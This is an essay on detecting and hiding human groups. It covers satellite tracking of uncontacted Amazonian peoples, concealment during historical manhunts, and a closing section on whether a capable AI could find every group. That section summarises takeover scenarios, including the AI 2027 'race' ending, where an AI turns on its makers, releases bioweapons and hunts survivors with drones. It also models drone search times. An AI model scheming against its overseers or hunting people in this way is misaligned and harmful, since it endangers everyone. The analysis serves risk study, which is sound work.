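How people get their food affects their visibility from orbit more than their number does. The table uses estimates from Walker and colleagues, except for the number of Mashco Piro, which comes from Survival International.

| Group | People | Forest cleared | Fires detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known gardening group, Brazil | 500 to 1,000 | 460 hectares since 2000 | 116 |
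| Moxihatetea, Brazil | Under 100 | 64 hectares since 2000 | 10, all at one site |
| Txapanawa, before contact in 2014 | 40 to 60 | About 1 hectare a year | None |
| A small gardening village, Peru | Under 50 | About 1.3 hectares a year until 2015, 3 in 2016 and 2017, then none | None |
| Mashco Piro, nomads, Peru | About 750 | Nearly impossible to track | Nearly impossible to track |

The largest gardening group would be easy to spot in satellite images. Its yearly clearings have grown by about 17 per cent a year since 2015. Births alone could not explain this, because Amazonian peoples recovering after contact have typically grown by only 3 or 4 per cent a year. Walker and colleagues suggest that steel tools may have made it easier to fell trees, in which case the growth in clearings partly reflects the spread of axes.

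Smaller gardening groups are visible in maps of forest loss but easy to lose track of. The Peruvian village in the table left no sign in five years of satellite data. Its people may have died, moved somewhere the researchers did not look, or stopped gardening. These would all look the same in satellite data.

Some groups have apparently stopped gardening because of outsiders. Survival International reports that the Awá of northeastern Brazil are believed to have given up their crops and become more nomadic to escape loggers, much as the Siriono of Bolivia broke into foraging bands a century ago. Walker and colleagues thought in 2016 that the Mashco Piro had probably made a similar change. People who abandon their gardens to escape intruders can become harder to see from the air, but they lose their most reliable food.

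The Mashco Piro may be the most numerous isolated people in the world, but satellites reveal almost nothing about them. Outsiders know about them mostly from chance meetings and from the temporary huts the Mashco Piro build on riverbanks when they come to fish and collect turtle eggs. More than 100 of them camped near a Peruvian village in 2013. A sharp satellite image could have shown the camp, but someone would have had to know where and when to order it.

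Teams usually have to search on foot to confirm that nomads are present. In July 2024 a Funai team entered the land of the Kawahiva, nomads in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, the team found footprints, abandoned huts, places where people had taken honey from trees, and a bowl made from a palm leaf. Some of the footprints were children's, so the team inferred that families were growing. The team did not try to meet the Kawahiva and did not encounter any of them.

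Another Funai team has followed the unnamed people of the Massaco territory in the state of Rondônia since 1988. In 1998 Massaco became the first territory that Brazil fully recognised solely for an isolated people whom no outsider had seen. According to Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted* (2025), the team covered about 65 kilometres in five days in early 2024 and found shelters, signs of hunting and sharpened stakes that the inhabitants had set in the trail as traps. An automatic camera also photographed nine men collecting axes and machetes that Funai had left there, so the pictures did not depend on someone happening to walk past.

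If the team could notice traces within ten metres on either side of its route, it inspected 1.3 square kilometres, or about 0.03 per cent of the territory. It succeeded because its leader, Altair Algayer, had three decades of experience and knew where to look. He follows trails and checks fruit trees, old fireplaces and trees felled for honey. Antenor Vaz, who led the early work at Massaco with a colleague, told Mongabay that even the way a person cuts wood with a steel knife can distinguish an isolated group from its neighbours. Trackers can therefore detect and identify people from the same trace, which the satellite programs rarely do. But they need weeks on foot and years of training, and they usually begin with a report from somebody who lives nearby.

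Hunger or accident can end isolation without any search. In February 2025 a young man walked into a riverside community in the Brazilian Amazon because his fire had gone out. UOL's *Desmatamento se aproxima de povos isolados na Amazônia brasileira* (2025) reports that his people had lived in the area for centuries, although Funai confirmed their existence only in 2021. In November 2026 a group of Awá came to a village of the Guajajara, an Indigenous people who share their forest, accepted food and then went back into the forest. Villagers filmed them on their phones. dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) gives their number as 15, while *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Survival International's figure of about 20. Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said the approach might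 be a plea for help, since loggers and miners can trap isolated groups in shrinking areas of forest.

### How many groups are there?

Funai had 115 isolated groups on its register in December 2025 and had confirmed 29 of them, according to *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy* (Gonçalves, 2025). The other 86 were still under analysis. The minister gave a total of 114 in November 2026, which also includes groups with little contact. Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados* divides an earlier total of 114 into 29 confirmed groups, 25 under study and 60 whose information Funai was still assessing. A group might enter the last category because people in a nearby town had seen it once or twice.

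Survival International counts at least 196 groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil, and says that reports it has not yet verified could bring the total to 225. It requires credible evidence to count a group, whereas Funai requires official confirmation. In 2000 its estimate was "at least 70". The count has risen since then because neighbouring communities have watched the forest more closely, communications have improved, and loggers and miners have forced more groups into the open.

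Each of the 86 unconfirmed records exists because somebody reported a sign of a group, so most of these groups have probably not escaped detection. Some records could also be mistaken, or describe one nomadic group seen in two places. A people of whom nobody had ever found a trace would not be on the register, so neither total can show how many groups remain unknown.

Slow administration explains some of the gap between 115 and 29. Funai has 12 field teams for the whole country, and Marco Aurélio Milken Tosta, who runs its work on isolated peoples, admits it cannot investigate all the records it should. Few people can both read the traces and endure the expeditions. Funai was also slow to act on groups it had confirmed. It confirmed the Kawahiva in 1999 and filmed some of them in 2011, but teams only began marking their land's boundary in 2026, as Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de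 terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos* reports.

Governments may also prefer not to know that an isolated people exists, because once a state recognises a people, it has to consider their right to land that ranchers, miners or oil companies may want. Vaz counts 188 records of isolated peoples in South America, of which states recognise 60. Survival International accuses officials in Jair Bolsonaro's government of suppressing evidence of isolated people in one Brazilian territory so that ranchers could use it. Fábio Ribeiro, who coordinates a Brazilian observatory of isolated peoples, complains that Funai needs something close to a photograph to prove that a group exists, while a developer needs only a statement that nobody is there.

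If satellites could photograph the Kawahiva as readily as a cattle ranch, confirming their existence would take less time and denying it would be harder. Funai's totals don't show how many of the 86 records still need an expedition and how many remain unconfirmed after one.

### Who should have the coordinates?

Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples in 1987. Until then, government expeditions sought them out, often with good intentions, and many of the people they met soon died of influenza and other common infections. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* quotes a Survival International anthropologist as saying that half of a people commonly died within a year of contact, even when the expedition brought doctors. Funai's teams now watch from a distance and try to keep invaders out. They also leave axes and machetes in the forest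 so that people whose tools have worn out won't look for new ones on nearby farms.

Walker and his colleagues have used satellite data to argue both for and against this policy. In 2016 they found that only one of eight gardening groups was large and clearly growing. They recommended that governments contact the groups that were not growing, provided that doctors and supplies would be available long-term. Their reasons were that deaths after contact had fallen over the past century and that miners and loggers might reach the groups first. By 2023 Walker and three colleagues, two of them new to this work, saw the largest group's growth as tentative support for leaving people alone, though they still thought the smaller groups were in serious danger.

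Satellite images cannot settle this. They show the area of a group's gardens but not how many of its children survived, and they miss nomadic groups altogether. They also have no bearing on whether a group that has clearly refused contact should have to accept visitors because its gardens are not expanding.

The same image can help protect a group or help someone harm it. Proof of a village can persuade a court to close the land to loggers. Funai published the Massaco photographs partly to show that people live there. Guenter Francisco Loebens, who works on isolated peoples for a Catholic advocacy group, told Mongabay that land grabbers have destroyed traces of such peoples to claim that the forest was empty. Being invisible to officials is dangerous for a group in that position. Milken Tosta disputes that unconfirmed groups are always worse off, and told O Povo (*Brasil lidera número de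 povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção*, 2025) that many of them already live inside protected areas.

A judge needs to know only which area to protect, so an exact location is more useful to an intruder. In 2014 Walker and colleagues therefore replaced village names with letters, explaining that adventurers, missionaries, drug traffickers, loggers and settlers had sought out isolated people and harmed them. The code for the 2023 paper is public, but the data are withheld. Survival International also does not share location details, especially where few people know them.

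Keeping coordinates secret protects a gardening village less than it once did, because anyone can search the forest-loss maps and fire alerts for free. The protection also depends on who has the coordinates. Kesler and Walker offered theirs to people who had verifiable links to research bodies or governments and could give assurances that they would not share them or use them to make contact. According to Fiona Watson of Survival International, an evangelical pastor took charge of the Brazilian government's unit for isolated peoples under Bolsonaro and gained access to the peoples' locations. She told the Associated Press that the missionaries' aim was to force contact and "save souls" (Grattan, 2025, *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*).

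## How have people stayed hidden from searchers with modern sensors?

Funai's teams in Brazil look for people who probably don't know that satellites exist. Armies and police forces have also searched for people who knew roughly what equipment they had to evade. The table compares five of these searches with one for four Colombian children lost after a plane crash.

| People hidden | Where | How long | Main sensors | What ended the search |
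|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of soldiers and labourers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail | Southern Laos, with up to 19,000 km of roads and paths | 1968 to 1973 | About 20,000 microphones and vibration sensors; aircraft with infrared cameras | A North Vietnamese invasion drew the aircraft elsewhere |
| Joseph Kony and a few hundred fighters, later about 100 | Central African forest and savannah, an area about the size of California | 2011 to 2017, with American help | Surveillance aircraft, satellites, radio interception | The searchers gave up |
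| Osama bin Laden, with about two dozen relatives and helpers | A walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan | More than nine years, at least the last five in this house | Satellites, phone interception | A courier led the CIA to the house |
| 251 hostages | Gaza, 365 sq km | Two years for the last survivors | Drones, phone interception | Negotiated releases, for most survivors |
| Tom Phillips and his three children | Bush and farmland around Marokopa, New Zealand | Three years and nine months | Thermal cameras, drones, motion-activated cameras | Police answered a report of a burglary |
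| Four lost children | About 320 sq km of Colombian rainforest | 40 days | Helicopters, dogs | Indigenous volunteers found them on foot |

### Twenty thousand sensors in the forest

North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and footpaths through southern Laos. In 1966 a group of American scientists known as the Jasons proposed lining it with mines and battery-powered sensors. The resulting sensor network, Operation Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. Its equipment cost $1.68 billion, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official history of the US Air Force's campaign against the trail.

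According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), aircraft dropped the network's sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Some hung in the trees by camouflaged parachutes and picked up the sounds of engines and voices. The most common type buried itself in the ground and recorded vibrations, leaving only an antenna that looked like a weed above the surface. The batteries ran down within weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements.

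The signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so other aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers matched each signal to a position on a map of the trail. If a convoy set off one sensor and then, two minutes later, another 500 metres along the road, it was travelling at about 15 kilometres an hour, and an analyst could work out where it would be in ten minutes. Bombers could sometimes arrive in five minutes. The analysts also had to discard false alarms from thunder, rain and frogs.

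The air force reported destroying or damaging 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee pointed out that the last figure was much higher than the American embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent.

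Eduard Mark, a later air force historian, found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. The match is poor for 1970–71. Nalty puts imports at fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, so the air force claimed more trucks in that one season than North Vietnam had imported in the previous three years. That figure is possible, because the claims include damaged trucks, which mechanics could repair and pilots could hit again. But nobody could count the wrecks on the ground, and the published totals do not show how many trucks the sensors helped to find.

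Estimates of the supplies that got through are more useful. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, a former head of intelligence for the air force in Vietnam, thought air power could stop only 10 to 15 per cent of it. By either estimate, enough got through for North Vietnam to keep fighting, because its commanders could avoid battle when supplies ran low.

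The sensors' main weakness was that they could monitor only the roads where aircraft had dropped them, and analysts chose from roads they already knew about. North Vietnam was building one or two miles of new road a day at the height of the bombing. In the spring of 1972, its tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected. When the American air commander in the Pacific asked how his staff had missed them, the analyst C. V. Sturdevant replied that the sensors covered only part of the road system. He thought more sensors and better reconnaissance could have detected the build-up, but at a prohibitive cost.

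### Decoys, trellises and a stove without smoke

The North Vietnamese learned to recognise the aircraft that dropped sensors, which dived at a shallower angle than bombers and whose cargo seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers could then search for the sensors and destroy them, or play recordings of truck noise beside them. They drove animals along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse a chemical sensor that Americans called the "people sniffer". Convoys set off in the late afternoon, after the daytime patrols had left and before the night patrols arrived.

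Labourers covered the roads with vines, fresh branches and potted plants, and built bridges just below the surface of streams. By January 1973, according to Nalty, a truck could drive the whole trail under cover except where it crossed water. Anti-aircraft guns also helped hide the trucks by forcing American crews to search from higher up, where their sensors worked less well.

Decoys had mixed results. In *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, a paper published by the CIA, Puchalla describes what American photo interpreters found, mostly in North Vietnam. Soldiers there built wooden aircraft, dummy missiles and guns made of poles. They painted bomb craters on a runway to make it look out of use, but the craters cast no shadows. Crude dummies could still fool a pilot flying past at high speed, who had no time to check their dimensions.

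Camouflage sometimes revealed what it was meant to hide. Road crews in Laos covered new stretches with bamboo trellises and foliage, but the trellises formed a regular grid that showed image interpreters where the road ran. Bushes planted to cover vehicle tracks stood out because they were too evenly spaced. Tying living treetops together over a road worked better.

Puchalla concludes that the deception generally failed against careful interpreters. His evidence is biased toward that conclusion because he could describe only the tricks that somebody had detected. A fuel tank that interpreters never found would not appear in his paper, and the tanks of 1972 suggest that they missed a good deal.

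The best-known countermeasure was a stove that Hoang Cam, a Vietnamese army cook, devised in 1952 during the war against France, after French aircraft repeatedly bombed troops whose cooking had given away their position. VietNamNet's *A kitchen god* describes how he dug a hearth into a slope, ran several long channels from it, and covered them with branches and damp earth. The smoke spread through the channels and seeped out close to the ground, where it looked like morning mist and soon vanished. Because the hearth was below ground, its light did not show at night.

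Veterans of the Ho Chi Minh Trail say the stove let them cook without the crews of American spotter planes noticing. These accounts come from survivors, and nobody seems to have compared units that used the stove with units that did not. The principle is sound against anyone looking for smoke or flames, but it is less clear how well the stove hid heat, because the fire also warmed the earth around it.

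### Kony outlasted the search

Joseph Kony founded the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducted tens of thousands of children and used many of them as soldiers. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2005. Three years later, Ugandan aircraft bombed his camps in a national park in northeastern Congo, but he had already left, reportedly after a warning. His followers split into small groups and spread across Congo, the Central African Republic and what is now South Sudan.

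In October 2011 President Obama sent about 100 American troops to help the Ugandan army find Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army. They brought surveillance aircraft and intelligence analysts, and in 2014 the United States added Osprey aircraft, which can land without a runway, so soldiers could reach reported camps sooner. According to people who left the group, Kony had largely given up radios and satellite phones and sent messengers on foot. Herders, hunters and poachers used the same forests, so aircraft crews that recorded a campfire did not know who had lit it.

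Kony also spent time in Kafia Kingi, a disputed border area under Sudan's control that American and Ugandan troops were not free to enter. In 2013 three advocacy groups, including the Enough Project, published satellite images of what they believed was one of his camps there, which by then appeared to be empty. His pursuers therefore sometimes had a good idea where he was but lacked permission to follow him.

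The search did much more damage to Kony's army than to Kony himself. Aircraft dropped leaflets and broadcast messages urging fighters to come home, and many did. Dominic Ongwen, one of Kony's senior commanders, surrendered in January 2015. By 2017 American commanders thought that fewer than 100 fighters remained and no longer considered the group a serious threat. The United States and Uganda ended their part in the search that spring, after the United States had spent nearly $800 million. Kony was still free in November 2025, when the International Criminal Court confirmed the charges against him in his absence.

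### A large house with no telephone

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, escaped from American and Afghan forces in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in December 2001. By 2006 he was living on the upper floors of a new three-storey house about a mile from Pakistan's main military academy, in the garrison town of Abbottabad.

Osama bin Laden had no phone or internet connection at his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He wrote letters on a computer and saved them to memory sticks, which a courier carried away for others to send. The courier reportedly kept the battery out of his mobile phone until he was more than an hour's drive from the house. The CIA spent years identifying the courier, using what prisoners said about him and intercepted calls. In August 2010 its agents followed the courier's car to Abbottabad.

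Osama bin Laden's house interested CIA analysts as soon as they saw it. It was much larger than its neighbours and had walls up to 5.5 metres high, including one that screened an upstairs balcony. The people inside burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. Having no phone line or internet connection had protected bin Laden from interception, but it looked odd for a house of that size and became evidence that somebody important lived there.

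The Abbottabad compound's lack of phone and internet connections was informative only in combination with the courier, the walls and the builder's obvious wealth. It did not lead the CIA there. Most homes in Pakistan had no internet connection in 2010, so a search for unconnected houses would have produced millions of false alarms.

Sensors could not establish who lived there either. Satellite images showed a tall man walking in the garden, but a cover over part of it helped to hide him, and nobody could get a clear view of his face. The CIA also had a Pakistani doctor run a vaccination campaign in the town to try to get DNA from the children in the house, apparently without success. When President Obama ordered the raid, his advisers' estimates of the probability that the man was bin Laden ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. American commandos confirmed that it was him when they entered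 the house and killed him on 2 May 2011.

### Hostages under constant surveillance

Hamas and other armed groups took 251 people from Israel into Gaza on 7 October 2023, some of them already dead. Gaza is less than a thousandth the size of the area where Kony hid, and Israel had spent decades gathering intelligence on it. Israeli drones flew over Gaza day and night, and the United States and Britain flew surveillance missions to help look for hostages.

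The captors could hide the hostages among about 2.2 million people and in a network of tunnels that Israeli officials estimated at 560 to 720 kilometres. A drone camera cannot see into a tunnel or a back bedroom. Guards also moved the hostages, so an accurate report of their location could be out of date before soldiers acted on it.

Israeli forces rescued eight hostages alive in two years. About 160 others came home through negotiated or unilateral releases, including the last 20 living hostages, whom Hamas freed in October 2025. Still, Israel could find some of the hostages. In June 2024, after weeks of preparation, its commandos rescued four of them from two apartments in Nuseirat. Gaza's health ministry said the raid killed at least 274 Palestinians.

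Locating hostages did not always make it possible to rescue them. Guards had orders to shoot their captives if soldiers approached, and in late August 2024 they killed six in a tunnel in Rafah as Israeli troops operated nearby. After that, Israeli commanders had to consider whether searching an area would endanger hostages held there.

In another case, Israeli soldiers failed to identify people who were trying to be found. In December 2023, three hostages who had escaped their captors wrote "SOS" and a plea for help on cloth and hung it on a building in Gaza City. A drone recorded the signs, but soldiers suspected a trap. When the men came out a short time later, shirtless and carrying a white flag, soldiers mistook them for a threat and shot them dead.

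### A father and three children in the bush

Tom Phillips, a New Zealand farmer in a custody dispute, took his three children, aged five, seven and eight, from the small settlement of Marokopa on 9 December 2021. He had already taken them into the bush for 18 days that September, leaving his truck on a beach below the high-tide mark.

New Zealand Police's *Police release further detail about search for Phillips family* (2025) lists the equipment they used to look for the family, including thermal cameras, motion-activated cameras and military helicopters. In April 2025 the aircraft maker Airbus flew drones over the search area for 111 hours in two weeks. The police concentrated on finding a campsite or a supply route, but they found no campsite while the family was missing.

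For comparison, the Austrian drone that detects people under trees would search about 12 square kilometres in 111 hours at its tested speed, or 44 to 111 square kilometres at the higher speeds its designers hope for. The area within 10 kilometres of Marokopa is 314 square kilometres, part of it sea. The Airbus drones are faster and carry different cameras, so they probably covered more ground but saw less through the leaves.

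Phillips's camps would have been hard to see from any aircraft. New Zealand Police's *Further campsites found in Phillips investigation* (2025) describes two large, partly buried shelters under a lot of vegetation. The family moved between these and other sites on the coast, on farmland and in the bush. Local search and rescue staff found the two shelters only in the weeks before 24 October 2025, although by then Phillips was dead, his children were safe and nobody was trying to stop the search.

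People saw the family several times. On 28 May 2023 a woman on the main road to Marokopa called the police about a man who had asked for help with a stranded car. She had photographed him, and her mother-in-law thought he was Phillips. News Wire's *Tom Phillips inquiry finds agencies could have brought the children home sooner* (2026) reports that police sent a unit, diverted it to another call and then marked the job as needing no further action. The woman contacted the police again in September, after she recognised the man's boots in news coverage of a bank robbery.

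In October 2024, pig hunters filmed Phillips and the children walking with large packs. Police searched for three days with a military helicopter and found "nothing further of significance" (Te Ao Māori News, 2024). The police say they also sometimes detected the family moving but could never intervene safely, because Phillips was armed and the children were with him.

The search ended on 8 September 2025, when police responded to a burglary in the town of Piopio. Phillips, who had one child with him, shot and badly wounded an officer, and police shot him dead. Information from one of the children then led officers to a camp about two kilometres away, according to New Zealand Police's *Update 4* (2025). Police believe a few people had helped Phillips over the years.

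A public inquiry found in September 2026 that the police had started too slowly. They treated the second disappearance as a family matter and at first launched neither a search nor a criminal investigation. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Deeply sorry’* reports that the inquiry thought the police should have sought warrants for surveillance devices before August 2023, used hidden road cameras earlier and offered a reward before June 2024. The newspaper's *‘Complex case’* reports that Deputy Commissioner Jill Rogers accepts that the police missed a "golden opportunity" in May 2023, but disputes that acting on it would necessarily have changed the outcome. Either way, Phillips's long success partly reflects how little equipment the police used in the first 18 months.

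### Four children who were only lost

On 1 May 2023 a small plane crashed in the Colombian Amazon, killing the three adults on board. Four Huitoto children survived. The eldest, Lesly, was 13 and the youngest was 11 months old. Searchers found the plane two weeks later, but the children had walked away from it.

More than 100 soldiers and dozens of Indigenous volunteers looked for the children. Helicopters dropped food and leaflets and played a recording of the children's grandmother, who told them in their own language to stay where they were. The searchers found footprints, bitten fruit, a nappy and a rough shelter. Volunteers reached the children on 9 June, about five kilometres from the wreck. General Pedro Sánchez, who led the operation, said that teams had passed within 20 to 50 metres of them without noticing.

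This is easy to believe in forest where a person can see only a short distance. The army said its searchers had walked about 2,650 kilometres. If each team could notice a child within 10 metres on either side, and no ground was covered twice, the teams together inspected 53 square kilometres, about a sixth of the search area. The children were also moving, so they could walk into an area a team had already checked.

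Nobody had camouflaged a shelter or told the children to avoid aircraft, though according to some press reports they were frightened and hid when they heard strangers. A few people under a rainforest canopy can therefore go unseen for weeks without any skill at concealment. If we had a record of only Phillips's first 40 days, we could infer very little from it about how well he hid.

### The danger of needing other people

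Nearly all these people were under leaves, a roof or several metres of earth. Most also gave off little that a sensor could record. Kony and bin Laden used messengers instead of phones, which emit radio signals, and Hoang Cam's stove dispersed cooking smoke so that it was harder to see.

Group size mattered less consistently. Four people can move camp overnight and leave little trace, and Kony's followers were harder to find after they split up. But thousands of people worked on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and its convoys were easier to hide than the network itself. The Americans knew throughout that the trail was there, but they could not tell which of its many roads was in use on a given night.

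People who stayed hidden for years needed supplies or messages from outside, and searchers often found them through those contacts. Bin Laden's courier kept him in touch with al-Qaeda and led the CIA to his house. Kony's messengers and commanders could defect. Phillips came out of the bush to steal, and died after a burglary. The New Zealand police were sensible to look for a supply route as well as a camp, though they did not find one in time.

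Sensors were more useful once a person had narrowed the search. After the courier had led agents to bin Laden's house, satellites could watch it for months, but they had presumably photographed it many times before without anyone noticing it. Published accounts may exaggerate this pattern, because intelligence agencies keep their best equipment secret. But agencies also protect informants, so the accounts could instead understate it.

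### Why the successes are misleading

Several of these searches were small, despite their advanced equipment. The Airbus drones flew for about 0.3 per cent of the time the Phillips family was missing. A handful of aircraft had to cover all of Kony's territory, and analysts had to go through the recordings. Israel was far better equipped in Gaza, but walls, tunnels and the risk to the hostages hindered its search.

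The searchers also had to respect limits. American forces could not send large numbers of ground troops into Laos, which was officially neutral, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. New Zealand's police needed warrants and wanted three children back alive. A government willing to burn the forest, arrest everyone in Marokopa or kill the people it was looking for would have had more options in each case, though not necessarily more success. The United States bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail very heavily and still could not close it.

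The choice of cases matters even more. Suppose 1,000 fugitives go into the woods and police catch 990 of them within a month. The other ten will get most of the books and documentaries, which may show that they all avoided phones, slept under trees and relied on a friend for food. If most of the 990 did the same, those habits would not explain why the ten escaped. The ten cases would still prove that hiding was possible, but anyone who copied them might have only a 1 per cent chance of staying free.

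## Could a capable AI find every human group?

The searches for Joseph Kony, Tom Phillips and the trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail each lacked enough aircraft, sensors or people to review the recordings. A capable AI might not have these shortages. Here, "capable AI" means an AI system, or many acting together, that plans, analyses and directs machines at least as well as the best human experts and has access to the world's sensors. No AI system has that access today, though most of the sensors it would start with already exist.

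The argument that it would find everyone has four steps:

1. Sensors already cover most of the Earth.
2. An AI could analyse everything they record.
3. Where they record too little, it could build more sensors and direct them.
4. No group of people would therefore stay unlocated.

The conclusion is only about whether an AI could locate every group. An AI that knew where a group lived might still be unable to get there, or have no reason to go.

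### What the sensors do not record

Planet Labs photographs nearly all the world's land about once a day, VIIRS scans for lights and larger fires every night, and NISAR's radar works through cloud. An AI could also search old images. If a group abandoned its garden in 2021 because aircraft kept passing over, Planet's archive probably still has images of it, and the AI could start searching from the garden's location.

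A satellite can pass over people every day without recording any sign of them. The nomadic Mashco Piro, for example, leave almost no trace in satellite data. If forest with a camp beneath it produces the same pixels as forest without one, no program, however capable, can tell the two apart.

A capable AI could do much better where a camp leaves several traces that are each too faint to notice. Suppose the Amazon's 5.5 million square kilometres contain 200 camps, or about one per 27,500 square kilometres. The AI finds ten faint signs in one square kilometre, such as a slightly thinner canopy or a few missing palms, each twice as common where there is a camp. Together they multiply the odds of a camp by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The odds rise from 1 in 27,500 to roughly 1 in 27, high enough to justify sending a drone.

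This works only if the signs are independent. A thick canopy would hide all ten, and a storm could produce several where nobody lives.

### Enough analysts for every image

An analyst who spent five minutes on each 2-by-2-kilometre square would need 3.1 million hours to go through one set of images of the world's land. Keeping up with Planet's daily images at that pace would take nearly 390,000 people working eight hours a day.

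AI could probably supply that much labour. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity because there would be so many of them. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each.

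About 130,000 of those copies, working round the clock at the speed of a human analyst, could examine all the world's land every day. There would be enough copies even if Karnofsky's estimate were a thousand times too high.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they might want to and does not discuss how they would find survivors. His argument therefore supports the second step and part of the third, but does not show that every group would be found.

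Running many copies of one program also helps less than their number might suggest, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If one mistakes a thatched roof for a fallen tree, the other 129,999 probably will too. The AI would also have trouble measuring how much it missed. Software for finding buildings makes more errors in the places least like its training examples, and few confirmed images of hidden camps exist to train it on. The AI could build its own camps in the forest and check whether its software detected them, much as the researchers near Linz tested their drone on volunteers. But it would build the kinds of camp it already knew about, so it could still miss a group that lived in some other way.

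### Factories for drones

If existing sensors are not good enough, the AI could make better ones. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. One of its two endings, "slowdown", leaves people in control. In the other, "race", an American company keeps using an AI despite signs that it is working against its makers. By the end of 2028, AI-managed factories are producing a million robots a month. Their economy could double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can still trade with people.

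In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

If robot production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the factories would make about 30 million more robots by mid-2030. A fleet of a million search drones would be only about 3 per cent of these. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain how the drones find anyone, and the hunt for survivors takes up less than a sentence. Submarines would be especially hard to find because water blocks light and most radio waves, although a crew has food for only about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues also present the scenario as one possible future among many, and consider their forecast much less certain after 2026. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median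 estimates were later. The race ending illustrates the third step of the argument but is not evidence for it.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they were. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, so Buterin thinks people should by then also have much better protection from infection. Cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, so drones would have to deal with far more survivors than a few sailors.

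Buterin admits that these measures would not stop small killer drones, but he thinks people could defend themselves with comparable machines. He also argues that defence need not be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

Buterin's reply does not depend on people hiding. His survivors could live in well-defended towns that satellites can photograph, so he is disputing whether the AI could reach them, not whether it could detect them. His argument still matters for a search, because a country that can shoot down drones can stop them from searching its land.

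He sets three conditions for such a defence. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable their systems by hacking, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition could hold or fail. In *AI 2027* it fails, because the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor and no rival remains. Karnofsky had already argued that a balance of power among many AIs would not protect people if the AIs' goals differed from ours and the AIs cooperated. Buterin is counting on some capable AIs staying loyal to the people they defend. The third step depends on whether they would at least as much as on how many drones a factory can make.

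### Ten thousand drones over the Amazon

Suppose nobody interferes with the search. We can estimate how long it would take with a formula from Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who helped the US Navy hunt German submarines during the Second World War. It gives the probability *P* that searchers moving at random over an area will find a particular target:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*)

*A* is the area, *v* is the searcher's speed and *t* is the searchers' combined search time. *W* is the sweep width, the effective width of the strip in which a moving searcher detects its target. A drone that inspects a strip 20 metres wide but detects only half of the groups within it has a sweep width of 10 metres.

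The formula comes from multiplying the chances of missing the target. Suppose a fleet searches at random and sweeps a thousandth of the forest each hour. It has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a given group in any one hour, and a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, about 37 per cent, of missing it for 1,000 hours in a row. By then the fleet has swept an area equal to the whole forest, but it has probably found only 63 per cent of the groups because its tracks overlap. It has to sweep three times the forest's area to find 95 per cent.

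Random search is a more cautious assumption than flying drones in parallel lines, which would waste less time but would let people walk from unsearched ground into ground the drones have already searched.

Suppose the AI sends 10,000 drones over 5.5 million square kilometres of rainforest, and each searches for ten hours a day at 50 kilometres an hour. With a sweep width of 200 metres, one drone sweeps 10 square kilometres an hour. Reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding any given group would take about 1.65 million flight hours, or 16 to 17 days for the whole fleet. If each drone inspects a strip only 20 metres wide and misses half of the groups in it, the search takes 20 times as long, or about 330 days.

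| Drone | Sweep width | Speed | Time for a 95% chance of finding a given group | Time for a 95% chance of finding all of 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, easy detection | 200 m | 50 km/h | 16 to 17 days | 45 days |
| Hypothetical, hard detection | 10 m | 50 km/h | 330 days | 2.5 years |
| Linz drone at its tested speed | 30 m | 3.6 km/h | 4.2 years | 11.5 years |

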